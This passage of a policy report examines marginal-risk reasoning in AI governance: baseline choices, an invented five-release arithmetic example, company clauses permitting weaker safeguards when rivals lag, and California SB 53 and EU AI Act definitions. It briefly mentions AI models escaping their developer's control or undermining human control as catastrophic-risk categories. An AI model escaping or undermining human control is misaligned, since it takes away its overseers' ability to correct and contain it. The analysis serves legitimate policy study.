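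5. Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk. Nobody can withdraw the general models, but it is feasible to act against versions tailored for this purpose and against the images' distribution.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have good safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk considerable. In their other example, software that searches for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. When they applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

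The judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024, long before a model could do what Astra did to a browser. Step 6 shows that the judgement depended on the researchers' assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not change the balance dramatically. OpenAI restricts Astra to try to preserve defenders' better access. If a model this capable became available with open weights, those restrictions would no longer preserve it.

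Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it can't settle whether to release the model, and that it doesn't cover harms nobody has thought of. The framework lets an analyst compare an open release with more than one baseline, such as the world as it is or the same model offered only through the developer's own service. The second comparison requires checking how well that service's safeguards work, instead of assuming that a closed model is safe.

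### Five small increases

The choice of baseline can determine whether anyone has to act. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they mean.

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, and 50 succeed with the tools that existed before language models. Five companies release models one after another. Each model raises the number of successes by 20% over the best model already available, and attackers always use the best one. Every company's rule is to add safeguards if its model increases successes by more than 25%.

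| Latest model | Successes | Increase over the previous best tool | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – | – |
| First | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 72 | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 86 | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 104 | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 124 | 20% | 149% |

If each company compares its model with the previous one, no company ever has to add safeguards, even though successes rise to two and a half times their original number. With the fixed baseline, the second company would have had to add them.

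Most of the increase also goes uncounted if each company measures its contribution as the effect of withdrawing its own model. Withdrawing the fifth model would lower successes from 124 to 104. Withdrawing any of the others would change nothing, because attackers would keep using the fifth. The five contributions therefore add up to only 20 of the 74 additional successes, or 27%. This is far below the 300% in the evacuation example because the models can replace one another.

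A fixed baseline can err in the other direction by requiring safeguards that make no difference. Suppose that a sixth company releases a model that is only as helpful as the third. Compared with a world without AI, it increases successes by 73%, so the company must add safeguards. But attackers will use the fifth company's more helpful model whether or not the sixth has safeguards. The safeguards would matter only if the other companies protected their models too, because an unprotected sixth model would then be the best tool available and would bring successes back up to 86.

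Both comparisons are useful. The fixed one shows how dangerous the overall situation has become, and the moving one predicts what a single company's restraint would achieve. A company that reports only the moving comparison can be accurate every time while the total risk keeps rising. The NRC's proposal to allow changes that cause no more than a minimal increase in risk could lead to a similar build-up, but a plant owner at least knows about all the changes to the plant, while no AI company knows everything about its rivals' models.

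The fixed baselines in the frameworks also differ. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so those models already gave help that the other two companies' baselines leave out. These baselines will become harder to measure, because people who have learned to work with AI will bring some of that knowledge to a trial even if researchers block every AI tool.

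### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

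The requirement to stay ahead of the rival would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards substantially. In a hypothetical case where a rival's filters stop 50% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still meet the requirement. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 490 would then get through instead of 100. The condition about overall risk therefore provides almost all of the protection. The capability levels are also broad, so two models could both count as High even if one is much more useful to an attacker.

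Google DeepMind has fewer conditions. As one factor among several, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same level with less effective safeguards, in which case its own release is less likely to add much risk. The framework doesn't require the company to announce when this factor has affected a decision. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

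Anthropic once promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies did. It gave up that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It still commits to describing a risk as significant even if its own share is small. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal risk (the risk its own models add) is low, while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, its chief executive, its board and an oversight trust must all approve it.

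Anthropic's policy also commits it to delay in two situations once a model can largely automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. But if several companies are level and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, so the decision would be left to its judgement in this case, which may be the most likely one.

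GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. It distinguishes this from the newer practice of letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's similar model has weaker ones.

The essay *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the reasoning more broadly. It argues that "someone else would do it" does not excuse putting everyone's lives at risk, and that developers should instead coordinate not to build systems with unacceptable risks. It adds that, with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share of the risk should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the industry had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a tenth of that would still be 1%, which nobody would accept from a power plant.

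Dividing the total this way works if each company adds a separate risk, such as losing control of its own model. It works less well for misuse, because attackers need only one model and the others may add no risk, as in the example of the five releases. Companies are therefore more justified in considering rivals' models when they assess how much their own could help attackers with weapons than when they assess accidents inside their own laboratories. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this distinction by listing rivals' models among the factors for deployment safeguards against misuse, but not for safeguards against a model that undermines human control.

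The objection about cooperation is harder to answer. A company may be right that its restraint would achieve little, but if every company reasons this way, they all contribute to the situation each uses as an excuse. To solve this, Anthropic proposes that outside bodies, preferably governments, judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers.

### What California counts as a material contribution

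Governments have started by turning parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and follow it. They must also describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but the law lets them choose those thresholds.

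The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

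OpenAI sets its definition of severe harm much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk can therefore count as catastrophic in California but fall below the level OpenAI's framework addresses. Companies handle this difference with separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that matches its practices to California and EU law, and Anthropic leaves the legal definitions to its compliance documents.

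SB 53 doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as material. One test could be whether the harm would have happened without the model. If every step of an attack is essential, a model that nothing could have replaced passes this test, but so does the email service that delivered the malicious file. Another test is whether the model greatly increased the probability or size of the harm. This is closer to marginal risk and requires a baseline.

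The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This protects the developer of a model that only wrote the cover letter for a virus someone else had designed, but it gives no guidance on whether a model that did four of ten necessary steps contributed materially. Evaluators could at least run the swap test with the best earlier tool in the model's place.

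An exclusion for public information comes closer to specifying a baseline. A model's output doesn't count if the same information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot's dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This prevents the drift in the five-release example, at least for information.

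What counts as a similar form is less clear. A model may collect public facts from forty papers, put them in order and adapt them to the equipment someone has, producing instructions that were not public. Much of the help in the computer-based biology study seems to have come from finding information, so a broad reading of the exclusion could remove a large part of the measured uplift that a narrow reading would keep. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply to what a model does as an agent.

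The law's single-incident limit matters for cyberattacks. In the ransomware model, AI more than doubled the yearly damage to small firms, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. The attacks are also directed by people, so they might not meet the law's condition about human oversight either. An AI model that adds harm by increasing the number of attacks can do a great deal of damage without creating a catastrophic risk under this law.

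### Models and systems in European law

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates models and systems separately. It treats a model as an essential component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give the companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, is responsible for testing the complete system.

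The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. This threshold is easy to apply before anyone knows how people will use the model, but it doesn't measure capability or uplift. It can therefore include low-risk models and miss riskier ones, since a small model in a critical pipeline may do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements.

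A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, takes on the duties of the system's provider. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must generally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. In the mental health chatbot example, rules like these could help an investigator find out what each company's software had passed on. They would not prevent the failure if each supplier described its own component accurately but nobody tested the components together.

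A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of systemic-risk models a way to show that they comply with the law. Signatories commit to building a risk model for each major harm, with scenarios of how the AI model could lead to it, and to estimating its probability and severity. This is the same kind of work as the cyberattack risk models, with the same gaps in the data. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must define their criteria in advance and justify them.

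Military pipelines fall largely outside these rules. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if their components come from companies it regulates. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the US federal government. That exclusion would cover a strike like the one on the school in Minab only if the strike was lawful, and the UN investigators and the US government disagree about whether the Minab strike was.
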